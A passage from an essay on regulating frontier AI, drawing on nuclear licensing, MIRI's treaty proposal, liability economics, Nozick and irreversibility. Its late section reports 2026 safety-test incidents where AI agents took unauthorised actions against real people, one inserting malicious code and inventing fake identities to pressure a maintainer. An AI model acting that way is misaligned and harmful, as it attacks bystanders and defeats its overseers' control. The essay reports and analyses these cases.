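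Changes to licensing will probably matter more for new reactors. In July the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). In October it finalised a rule that lets companies support an application with test data from government demonstration reactors (Newsroom America, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*). Another October rule is meant to settle most contested hearings in about a year and the simplest in six months. In November the agency limited its independent safety committee's work to novel designs and significant safety questions (Newsroom America, 2026, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*). Critics of nuclear regulation are getting much of what they asked for, but it will take years to learn whether reactors become cheaper.

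### How the world controls nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. These five promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in exchange kept the right to civil nuclear power.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the promise by tracking nuclear material. A country declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors measure it, seal containers, install cameras, and check whether any material is missing. They treat about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb. Exporting countries also refuse to sell sensitive equipment to buyers who won't accept inspection. They organised these export controls after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada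 had supplied for peaceful purposes.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. It's hard to say how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty limited the spread, because many countries never wanted a bomb, others had an American promise of protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes. Still, inspections made it easier for each country to believe that its neighbours weren't building bombs.

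The Non-Proliferation Treaty failed in several ways. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Iraq joined but ran a secret programme at undeclared sites, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then sought wider powers to visit such sites. In North Korea, inspectors noticed in 1992 that the country's plutonium figures didn't add up, but other governments could not agree on measures that would stop it, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

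The inspections are cheap compared with military spending, but enforcement has cost much more. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 largely over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, after IAEA inspectors had reported no evidence that Iraq had resumed its nuclear programme. A regime that relies on force can kill many people by mistake, and anyone who wants to enforce an AI treaty by bombing data centres has to account for that risk.

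### Where AI resembles each

| Feature | Power reactors | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed | Workers and people in the region | Cities, perhaps most of the world in a large war | Users and bystanders now; everyone, if fears of extinction are right |
| Is one failure bounded? | Yes, even at Chernobyl | One bomb, yes; a full nuclear war, perhaps not | So far, yes; for superintelligence, perhaps not |
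| What can inspectors count? | Fuel and plants | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Chips and data centres, but not ideas |
| Can they separate civil from military use? | Partly, by how far uranium is enriched | Partly, for the same reason | Hardly, since one model can do both |
| Does it copy freely? | No | Designs do, but material doesn't | A trained model does |

The entries on harm support the weapons analogy only if one accepts that superintelligence could kill everyone. Someone who expects AI accidents to stay about as bad as reactor accidents should worry about repeating what happened to nuclear power, losing AI's benefits as we lost clean electricity. This disagreement is about what AI will be able to do, which the nuclear comparison can't settle.

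Chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, while many countries have uranium in the ground. But controlling chips gets harder over time, since better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer chips each year. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has stayed about the same for decades.

It's also harder to separate peaceful from dangerous uses with AI than with uranium. Most reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%, so an inspector can learn something about a country's intentions from a sample. The distinction is imperfect even for uranium, because the same centrifuges can produce both. But a model that finds flaws in software can help a defender repair them or an attacker exploit them, and an inspector can't determine which use its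 owner intends by measuring the model.

The biggest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that a trained model can be copied. A thief with a stolen bomb design still needs fissile material, but one who steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) has the model and can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. Inspectors therefore have to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, when they know least about what it could do.

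### A treaty built on the weapons analogy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, has worked out in some detail what such a treaty might contain. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that governments build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal machinery they would need to stop AI development together, even before agreeing to use it. They compare building the Off Switch and then halting development with an American national project to win the race, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. In their judgment, only the Off Switch followed by a halt has a low risk of losing control of AI. They admit that this path would be difficult to carry out and would delay AI's benefits.

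The draft treaty is in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition and together control its executive council. The treaty measures training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that a run uses:

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
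- A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
- Anything smaller would be free of both.

The upper limit is strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty would exempt narrow systems such as self-driving cars. But for training runs in the middle band, the treaty would be a purer form of approval regulation than anything the FDA does.

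To verify all this, the coalition would track new chips from the factory and use intelligence agencies, electricity records and whistleblowers to find those already sold. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s, a common AI chip, or their equivalent outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A hidden cluster of that size, running at half its top speed for low-precision arithmetic, could pass the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP in roughly a week but would need about two years to reach the ban at 10^24.

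Limits on chips would not work for long by themselves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and nobody would be monitoring training runs that small. They therefore want to ban research that would make AI more capable in general, and to check on researchers through interviews and intelligence gathering. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", and that bans are not usually the best way to handle dangerous technology.

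Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to whatever means countries have for disrupting a project. The restrictions would last until alignment research had a record of several years of success, which might take decades. The proposal acknowledges that the political will doesn't exist, that the United States would give up its lead, and that governments could abuse the monitoring. It argues that a company or a few people in control of superintelligence would threaten liberty more than such abuse would.

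Scher and colleagues argue that accepting a 10% chance of extinction would be inconsistent with how society treats other risks, and they cite the nuclear industry's strict precautions against much smaller dangers. Someone who wants to deregulate reactors because they think those precautions are excessive can't use them as the standard for AI. They have to argue that a 10% chance of extinction would justify a treaty even if society were much more relaxed about everything else. I think they can make that argument, and it's a better one, but it depends entirely on the 10% figure.

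### Whether states would restrain themselves

Maxwell Tabarrok (not the Alex Tabarrok of the "invisible graveyard") draws the opposite lesson from the same history. In *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), he writes that governments regulated nuclear technology strictly, yet they cracked down on civilian use while racing each other to build the most dangerous weapons ever made. The weapons remained after the power industry stagnated. As part of a wider argument about governments' incentives, he expects AI regulation to slow down companies but not armies, so the worst uses of AI would advance relative to the good ones.

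This is about half right as history. The United States had used the bomb before any civil nuclear industry existed, so strict rules for reactors can't have caused the arms race. Domestic safety rules and the Non-Proliferation Treaty were also separate efforts. The safety rules may well have held back nuclear power, and the treaty probably did limit the spread of weapons, though it left the largest arsenals in place.

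A commenter on the essay, quetzal_rainbow, replied that leaving companies unregulated does not keep governments from working on AI, since the companies' success has already attracted their attention. Preventing governments from doing this work badly requires rules that bind governments. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, added in the same discussion that most people who campaign for a pause want it to cover the leading developers, but he agreed that the policies then under discussion might well spare them. Yudkowsky's moratorium, which would not exempt armies, is meant to prevent the outcome Tabarrok describes.

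But the nuclear powers wrote the nuclear rules and exempted themselves. MIRI's proposed treaty would put in charge the two countries with the most to gain from a secret project, the United States and China. Its supporters can answer that a government can control its bombs, whereas a superintelligence that nobody can align would be as dangerous to the government that built it as to any other, which gives governments a selfish reason to comply if they believe it. But a government that thought it could control the system would see it as the best weapon in the world, and the record of the five nuclear powers suggests that it would keep it.

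## Risks imposed on everyone

MIRI's case for a treaty depends on a 10% chance of extinction. An older argument from economics needs a much smaller number, and many libertarians already accept it for pollution:

1. People may take risks with their own lives, as patients do when they try a new drug.
2. A company that endangers other people should bear the cost. Otherwise it will take risks that pay off for the company but cost everyone else more.
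3. Courts usually make it bear the cost by awarding damages, so no agency has to approve the activity first.
4. Courts can't do this if the harm far exceeds everything the company owns, or if nobody is left to sue.
5. A company building superintelligence might cause a harm that large, and nobody outside the company has accepted the risk.
6. The usual reason for preferring lawsuits to advance approval therefore doesn't apply to that company.

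Most of the dispute is about how likely the harm is.

### Why the threat of a lawsuit is too weak

People and firms that can't pay for all the harm they might do take too little care. They also take up dangerous activities that they would avoid if they had to pay in full. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) set out the economics of this, using the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. That person would lose no more than if the damage were $30,000, because nobody can collect the rest. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

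In a simplified version of Shavell's model, a company spends x on care, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If the accident would do harm L, society is best off when the company chooses the x that minimises x + p(x)L. But a company with assets y can't pay more than y, so it minimises x + p(x)y. If y is much smaller than L, it spends too little.

Suppose an AI company is worth $500 billion and its next system has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people. The company's expected liability is at most $5 billion, while the expected number of deaths is 80 million. At $10 million a life, which is near what American agencies use when they weigh safety rules, the expected harm is $800 trillion. At $1 million a life, it is $80 trillion. A safety measure that cost $10 billion and halved the risk would prevent an expected 40 million deaths, but a company that considered only its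 liability wouldn't pay for it, because its expected liability would fall by at most $2.5 billion.

Even $5 billion in damages is too high an estimate, since no court would exist to award it. The company's owners and staff would die too, which should deter them much more than a lawsuit would. But they get a large share of the profits and bear only a tiny share of the deaths, and the risk of dying doesn't seem to deter them enough. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at roughly 10–25% and have kept building AI.

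The size of the problem depends on the probability:

| Chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths | Harm at $10 million a life | Harm at $1 million a life | Highest expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | $8,000 trillion | $800 trillion | $50 billion |
| 1% | 80 million | $800 trillion | $80 trillion | $5 billion |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | $8 trillion | $800 billion | $50 million |
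| 1 in a million | 8,000 | $80 billion | $8 billion | $500,000 |

At $10 million a life, a company worth $500 billion could pay for only one part in 160,000 of the harm in every row, so it is judgment-proof whatever the probability of extinction. Whether this matters depends on that probability. At one in a million, the company might easily do enough good to justify the risk, but the expected harm exceeds its entire value once the probability passes 1 in 160,000, or 1 in 16,000 if a life is valued at $1 million.

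Liability can still handle most of the harm that AI is likely to do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. A $500 billion company could pay for many such events. The argument for approving AI in advance therefore applies only to disasters too big for any company to pay for, which supports those who want a narrow exception.

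Being judgment-proof is also quite common. Shavell mentions nightclub fires, oil spills and drugs with bad side effects, so someone who wants looser rules for drugs can't justify strict rules for AI on this ground alone. They have to argue that the size of the possible harm sets AI apart.

Shavell considers several remedies, and most of them fail for extinction. The law could require insurance, but no insurer could cover a loss of $80,000 trillion, the value of 8 billion lives at $10 million each. Even for smaller disasters, Shavell (2005) finds in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that compulsory insurance makes companies more careful if the insurer can observe how careful they are, and less careful if it can't. The law could also require a company to own enough to pay for the harm, but no company does. The threat of prison wouldn't deter anyone from causing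 extinction, because nobody would be left to imprison them. The remaining option is safety rules that apply before the disaster, and Shavell warns that their quality depends on the regulator's ability to write them.

### How likely experts think extinction is

Expert estimates vary widely, partly because surveys ask about different events. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), their answers ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) put the same question to 241 language models. Their median was 10%, and nine in ten of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' agreement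 is weak evidence because they learned from much the same human writing.

Critics disagree about whether the researchers' survey overstates or understates the risk. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part and argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that questions like the survey's promote the idea that AI threatens our existence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts know little about the basic concepts of AI safety, which might make them too relaxed about the risk.

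In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel about a catastrophe smaller than extinction, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly enough to match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The chance of extinction must be lower.

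People who work on AI safety give higher estimates. In the February 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, 59 respondents gave a median chance of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, with answers from 5% to 95%. All of them were about to attend a summit on existential risk, and people who thought the risk negligible would probably not have joined. One respondent put the chance of extinction alone below 10%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, gave a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years, though he called current risks low (Maxwell 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*).

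Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, give estimates at the low end. In an earlier tournament, their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10–20%, but in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) he says that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess".

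At the superforecasters' 0.38%, the expected harm from AI as a whole is still about $300 trillion at $10 million a life, or $30 trillion at $1 million. If a single company accounts for a hundredth of the risk, its share is $3 trillion or $300 billion, and $300 billion is less than the company is worth. So someone who believes the superforecasters can reasonably doubt that the externality justifies stopping any one company. That is much harder to doubt for someone who accepts the researchers' median of 5%, although some of that 5% covers futures in which people lose power but survive.

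### Apocalypse insurance

In *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (2023), Nate Soares, MIRI's president, asked how a free market would handle risks imposed on others. He argues that a libertarian can consistently demand that a neighbour whose factory spreads lead dust pay for the damage. If the damage might exceed what the neighbour owns, insurance can cover the rest. Suppose a hundred people each have a 1% chance of causing damage worth ten times their wealth. On average one of them will, and the group can pay for the damage if each contributes a tenth of their wealth. Soares calls imposing large risks without money or insurance to cover them "theft with extra steps".

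Ordinary insurance wouldn't work for extinction, because an insurer would sell the cover for almost nothing, knowing it would never have to pay a claim. Soares therefore wants the company creating the risk to buy permission in advance from everyone it endangers, much as an airline might pay householders a very small sum for the chance that a plane will fall on them. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the essay objected that a policy that pays out in advance isn't insurance, which seems right but affects only what the proposal is called.

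If the company imposed a 1% risk of death on everyone and each life were valued at $10 million, it would owe each person $100,000. The company is worth $500 billion, so selling everything it owned would raise only $62.50 per person, enough to cover a risk of 1 in 160,000. If the risk is anywhere near the experts' estimates, the scheme would stop the company unless it could borrow against its future success. Soares intends this, because he wants premiums that make recklessness unaffordable.

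He admits that the details are difficult. Someone has to estimate the risk. A company might want to pay with a share of the wealth its AI would create, but that wealth wouldn't all belong to the company. Another company might produce the same wealth a little later and more safely, in which case the first should perhaps borrow only against the difference. It's also unclear whether the company owes anything to people who will never be born if it fails.

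Letting companies pay in promises could defeat the purpose. A commenter imagined OpenAI planning to keep 10% of the universe for itself, then settling its bill by agreeing to keep only 9%, which would leave the danger as great as before. But if companies can't pay this way, the scheme might ban a project with a 0.38% chance of destroying the world and a 99% chance of creating a permanent utopia. The commenter also tried a cash price, valuing the world at twenty years of economic output and spreading the cost of a 0.38% risk until 2100. This came to about $100 billion a year for the whole industry. Leading companies could conceivably pay that, though it puts no value on the lives lost. Soares agreed that the idea was underspecified and said he hadn't meant it as a policy. He wanted to show that even someone who distrusts government should object when companies gamble with other people's lives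 and can't cover the loss.

He wants states to enforce a worldwide shutdown. He would prefer an arrangement in which nobody trades with companies that can't cover their risks. But he doubts that the world can organise this, whereas states have at least cooperated to control nuclear weapons. He spent years on technical research partly because he didn't expect governments to succeed, and he turned to them "as a last resort" when the research made little progress. A shutdown is cruder than his insurance, which would let a company go ahead once its system was safe enough for it to afford the payments. The two have the same effect only while no company can meet that standard.

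### Nozick on risk

Robert Nozick considers paying everyone in advance as one option in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the best-known philosophical defence of a minimal state. He thinks of rights as boundaries around a person and asks when others may cross them without consent. He denies that paying for the damage is enough when people fear the act. A man who slips, breaks his arm and collects $2,000 may feel lucky. But if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do," he will spend the month afraid, and so will many people whom the stranger never touches or pays. Killing is a harder case because nobody can compensate the dead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* takes his view to be that an act needs the victim's consent if compensation is impossible.

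Risks are more difficult, because almost everything we do slightly endangers someone. Nozick considers multiplying the size of a harm by its probability and forbidding acts whose result is above some threshold. But the natural-rights tradition says that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, so it has no threshold to offer. He can't see a principled place to draw the line. A society could treat a risky act in three ways:

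- forbid it, even if it turns out to harm nobody;
- allow it if the person responsible pays those who are actually harmed;
- allow it if that person pays everyone who was put at risk.

For risks of death, Nozick thinks that paying everyone at risk may be the next best thing to compensating the dead. He also describes a cheaper method, in which the person responsible pays the victims' estates and people can sell their claims to a company while alive. This could work for car accidents, but after extinction there would be no estates to pay and no company to collect. Of his payment schemes, only paying everyone at risk in advance could work for extinction, and he expects that to be enormously cumbersome even for ordinary risks.

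The philosopher Charles Fried, whom Nozick discusses, justified everyday risks more simply, suggesting that people would agree to let each other impose normal risks of death because everyone gains the same freedom in return. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but hardly anyone outside an AI company can impose a comparable risk on its staff. This is probably the best philosophical reason for treating AI differently from cars, though it doesn't distinguish AI from a chemical plant.

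Nozick was reluctant to forbid an act merely because the person doing it couldn't pay for the harm it might cause. Someone with epilepsy might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone. If others, to protect themselves, ban that person from driving, he thought they owe compensation, perhaps enough for taxis. But he thought we owe nothing to someone we stop from playing Russian roulette on us, or to a manufacturer who has to give up an unusually dangerous process and can make money in other ways. An AI company forbidden to train its next model looks much more like the manufacturer than the driver.

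Other libertarians would protect the company. Murray Rothbard held that only a threat that is "palpable, immediate, and direct" justifies force, because fears about the distant future could excuse any tyranny. Walter Block argued that libertarian law permits both flying planes over people's houses and running nuclear plants. Matt Zwolinski has criticised this tradition for treating risk as all or nothing. One of Soares's commenters argued that if a neighbour stacks dynamite against your house but on his own land, you needn't wait until he lights the fuse, and even Rothbard might accept that. A libertarian who objects to regulation on principle could therefore support a ban on training superintelligence, but only if they concluded that the danger is already that plain.

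### What an AI company could reply

An AI company could say that the public shares the benefits as well as the risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts that rapid progress would bring gains including over a million fewer deaths from disease and ten more years of life expectancy. These gains should count against what the company owes, so if they were worth more than $100,000 to a person who faced a 1% risk, the company would owe that person nothing. But a dying man might gladly take a gamble that a young mother would refuse. Each of them can decide whether to take a risky drug, but superintelligence would force the same gamble on both.

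The company could also point out that we let planes fly over people who never agreed to it. This refutes the claim that nobody may ever impose a risk without consent, but it is a much weaker defense of a 1% risk. A technology that we expect to kill 80 bystanders does as much expected harm as a 1 in 100 million chance of killing 8 billion people, so someone who tolerates the first might have to tolerate the second, unless extinction is worse than the deaths added together. Airlines can also pay for the damage from a crash, and many of the people below take flights too. Even so, Nozick thought passengers should ultimately pay to soundproof houses near airports.

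Competition is a more serious problem. If one company stops, another may build the same system a few months later, so stopping the first might prevent very little harm. But every company can make this argument, and if courts accepted it, none would pay for a danger they create together. Charging each company for its share of the danger would solve this within one country. It wouldn't reach foreign companies, though, and a government is unlikely to charge its own AI project. A high charge in one country could even help a less careful developer abroad take the lead. The externality argument can justify restrictions at home, but they may not reduce the risk much without an international agreement.

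Finally, nobody knows how to price the risk. A commenter who had worked in insurance noted that insurers routinely exclude wars and nuclear accidents, and extinction has no past cases from which to calculate a premium. People also differ in what they would accept. One commenter would take a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but would refuse any amount if they already had $50 million. If the company needed everyone's agreement, a single rich person could block it.

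The price of a risk isn't zero just because it is unknown, but somebody has to choose a number, and this should worry libertarians most. Another commenter argued that lawmakers would be punishing people for harm they might do, and could use the same discretion against activities that ought to thrive in a free society. People can also invent externalities, as a preacher might by claiming that homosexuality brings hurricanes as divine punishment. A court can dismiss the preacher's claim for lack of evidence, but on AI it would hear qualified witnesses whose estimates of the risk ran from almost zero to 99%. A government could avoid setting a price by capping the computing power that companies may use, as MIRI's treaty would, but whoever chose the cap would still have to decide which witnesses to believe.

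## Irreversible harm and trial and error

Courts correct only a small share of companies' mistakes. If a toaster burns the bread, buyers rarely sue. They return it and warn other people, the company loses money, and its engineers change the design or a rival sells a better one. This process can correct a fault that nobody foresaw. Critics of regulation trust it more than advance approval, because an agency has to guess which products will turn out badly before buyers have tried them. A company's wrong guess usually hurts only the company and some of its customers.

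Trial and error works only if people notice the mistake, whoever made it bears enough of the consequences to want to fix it, and there is time to do so. There is usually time with drugs and reactors. People survived thalidomide and the Browns Ferry fire and learned from them, but a failure of superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it.

### The argument that there is only one try

Yudkowsky and Soares set out this argument in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Before" is the period when AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "After" begins once it could if it preferred to. Researchers can safely run tests only Before, but their methods have to keep working After.

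Yudkowsky and Soares compare building a superintelligence to making your co-worker Bob the dictator of a country. You could test him first by making him mock dictator of a town, but the townspeople could still beat him up if he abused his power, and he would know it. Researchers could similarly trick a weak AI into believing it could seize power, then train it not to. But an AI that falls for the trick differs from one that has a real opportunity and understands it. Some people hope that several superintelligences would keep each other in check. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that "we only get one shot at the clever scheme working".

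Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, uses space probes to illustrate the problem. The engineers of Viking 1, which landed on Mars in 1976, had designed it to accept software updates by radio. In 1982 they sent an update meant to protect its battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The probe could no longer receive a correction, and they never regained contact. The mistake had removed the means of fixing it, and he fears the same from an AI that resists being changed.

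Yudkowsky denies that experiments on today's models are useless, though critics often read him that way. His concern is whether what researchers learn before AI can overpower humanity will be enough for them to succeed once it can. He grants that NASA learned a great deal from earlier missions and ground tests, but it still lost the $813 million Mars Observer three days before the probe was due to enter orbit.

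The disagreement is older than this essay. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, answered that researchers would still learn a lot about alignment from trial and error. Sam Marks, another AI researcher, thought that models might try to deceive people before they were any good at it, which would give researchers some chances to fix the problem. A commenter on the 2026 essay said the remaining dispute is about how much of the learning carries over, a quantitative question that historical analogies can't settle. Another pointed out that a badly aligned AI might merely cheat at its tasks, in which case people could survive the failure and try again. A Lawfare review of the book similarly criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for not settling how hard alignment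 is or what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the argument counts against licensing as well as against free markets. They imagine aliens who offer Earth great wealth for making an interstellar delivery but will destroy the planet if the delivery fails. Scientists with Newton's physics would have many successful predictions and one small anomaly in the orbit of Mercury. A regulator would have to refuse permission because of that anomaly, since Newton's laws fail at the speeds the delivery requires. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a real regulator would know to refuse, and they would rather nobody attempted the delivery. An agency that approves AI models would be in much the same position, because its good test results would come from the wrong conditions.

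### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, set out a general way to analyze irreversible decisions, such as whether to build on wild land. You can leave the land alone this year and still build next year, but once you build, you can't get the wilderness back. Someone who compares only the average benefits of building and preserving will build too readily, because they leave out option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

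In a simple version for AI, building it now yields a gain of 100 with probability 0.9 and a loss of 1,000 with probability 0.1. The average is 90 − 100 = −10, so never building, which yields 0, is better. Waiting reduces the payoff by 5 but, with probability q, reveals whether the AI is safe. People then build it only if they learn that it's safe. Waiting is therefore worth 90q − 5 on average, which is better than never building once q exceeds about 6%.

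If the loss is only 50, building now yields 90 − 5 = 85. Waiting yields 80 + 5q, because people who learn nothing will build anyway. Even if they are certain to learn the truth, waiting only equals building now. The results for other losses are:

| Loss if the AI is dangerous | Value of building now | Waiting is the best choice if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 85 | Never |
| 100 | 80 | 50% |
| 500 | 40 | 10% |
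| 1,000 | −10 | 5.6% |
| 10,000 | −910 | 5.6% |

The required chance of learning is the same in the last two rows because, once the loss is that large, the alternative to waiting is never building. A bigger disaster makes building now look worse, but only learning can make waiting better than a permanent ban.

The case for waiting also requires the loss to be irreversible. If the loss of 1,000 arrives as 100 a year for ten years, and people notice after the first year and switch the system off, they lose only 100. Building now is then worth 80, and waiting is better only if it has more than an even chance of revealing the truth. Most products are like this, so someone can favour waiting before building superintelligence but not before building a new toaster.

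This creates a problem for the strongest version of the one-try argument. If nothing that researchers learn Before would apply After, q is close to zero, so a pause has no purpose and a permanent ban would be better. Supporters of a pause have to believe that research can make progress without the dangerous test, perhaps by producing a theory good enough to predict how a much more capable system would behave. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this, since they say that engineers with a solid understanding of their work occasionally succeed the first time, but they think AI research is very far from that kind of understanding.

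### Precaution for some risks only

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long criticised the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should restrict an activity until someone shows it to be safe. He argues that restrictions carry risks too, so the principle would also forbid them. But his *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) defends two narrower principles. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. When the worst outcome is catastrophic, they should take special precautions against it.

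Sunstein reached his position while thinking mainly about the environment, so a critic of the FDA who applies it to AI is less open to the charge of special pleading. The position also suggests a milder policy than a halt. Governments could build MIRI's Off Switch without yet using it, which would give them the option to halt later. Until somebody used the switch, the burden would be limited to monitoring chips and negotiating.

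The word "irreversible" has several meanings, though. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) points out that any loss is irreversible in the trivial sense that time doesn't run backwards. The word can also refer to the value of staying flexible, or to the loss of something unique. Human extinction is irreversible in both of these narrower senses, and it would also end everyone's ability to make later choices. An AI that wrongly rejects a mortgage application does irreversible harm only in the trivial sense, so this argument does not support Colorado's rules on algorithmic discrimination.

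### Going slowly

A government has options between building everything now and building nothing. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which many industries can adopt a productive new technology that might turn out to be harmful, and society learns about the harm over time. In this model, the best path is gradual adoption, usually slow at first and faster later. Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly because they don't bear all the damage.

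Their most surprising result is that society should adopt a technology more slowly the faster it improves, if the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. This is because people lose more by committing to a more powerful technology before they understand it. A uniform rule for every industry helps but usually isn't enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, the original working paper pointed towards a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular industries.

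For superintelligence, this model supports caution in general better than it supports any particular policy. It is about how widely industries use a technology, while Yudkowsky fears that the danger begins when a company trains a sufficiently capable AI system, even if no industry has adopted it. The model also assumes that society learns simply because time passes, but some of the most important facts about AI might emerge only when somebody builds a larger system.

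Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) include both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. Scaling up a technology teaches people about it but risks committing them to something dangerous, while waiting is safer but delays the benefits. They propose a limit on how far a company may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. They prove that such a limit gives the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows. The limit stops a company from going faster but lets it go slower, which does society no harm if the company has bad news that the regulator lacks.

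The limit still depends on evidence reaching the regulator. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), notes that the people who know most about a new technology often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, and so have little reason to report their beliefs honestly. In a mild example of this difficulty, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said this was to avoid helping other developers go faster, which is a reasonable motive, but the redactions leave everyone else less able to learn.

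### The incidents of 2026

A series of accidents during safety tests provides the best evidence that people can still correct mistakes made with AI. On 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, noticed data leaving one of its systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Its researchers had been testing how well AI agents could break into a simulated computer network. They had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour.

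AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of harm outside the test. It then began adding live monitoring, tighter limits on internet access, and checks that each task was solvable as intended.

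A model tried to deceive people before it was good enough to succeed, and researchers caught and studied it. Marks had predicted something like this in his reply to Yudkowsky. Companies release models gradually partly because they hope to find such faults while they are small, and people who regard AI as a normal technology expect plenty of time to fix them.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four similar failures, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside company had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records of its tests. It did not find the fourth, which happened in January, until August. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing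 else as serious.

These investigations worked, but much depended on luck. AISI says that in several cases the outcome depended only on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. The unauthorised actions had begun three days before the alert. AISI also admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames poor security and two faults in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. It had described both faults in earlier reports on its models but hadn't removed them.

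### When the test itself misleads

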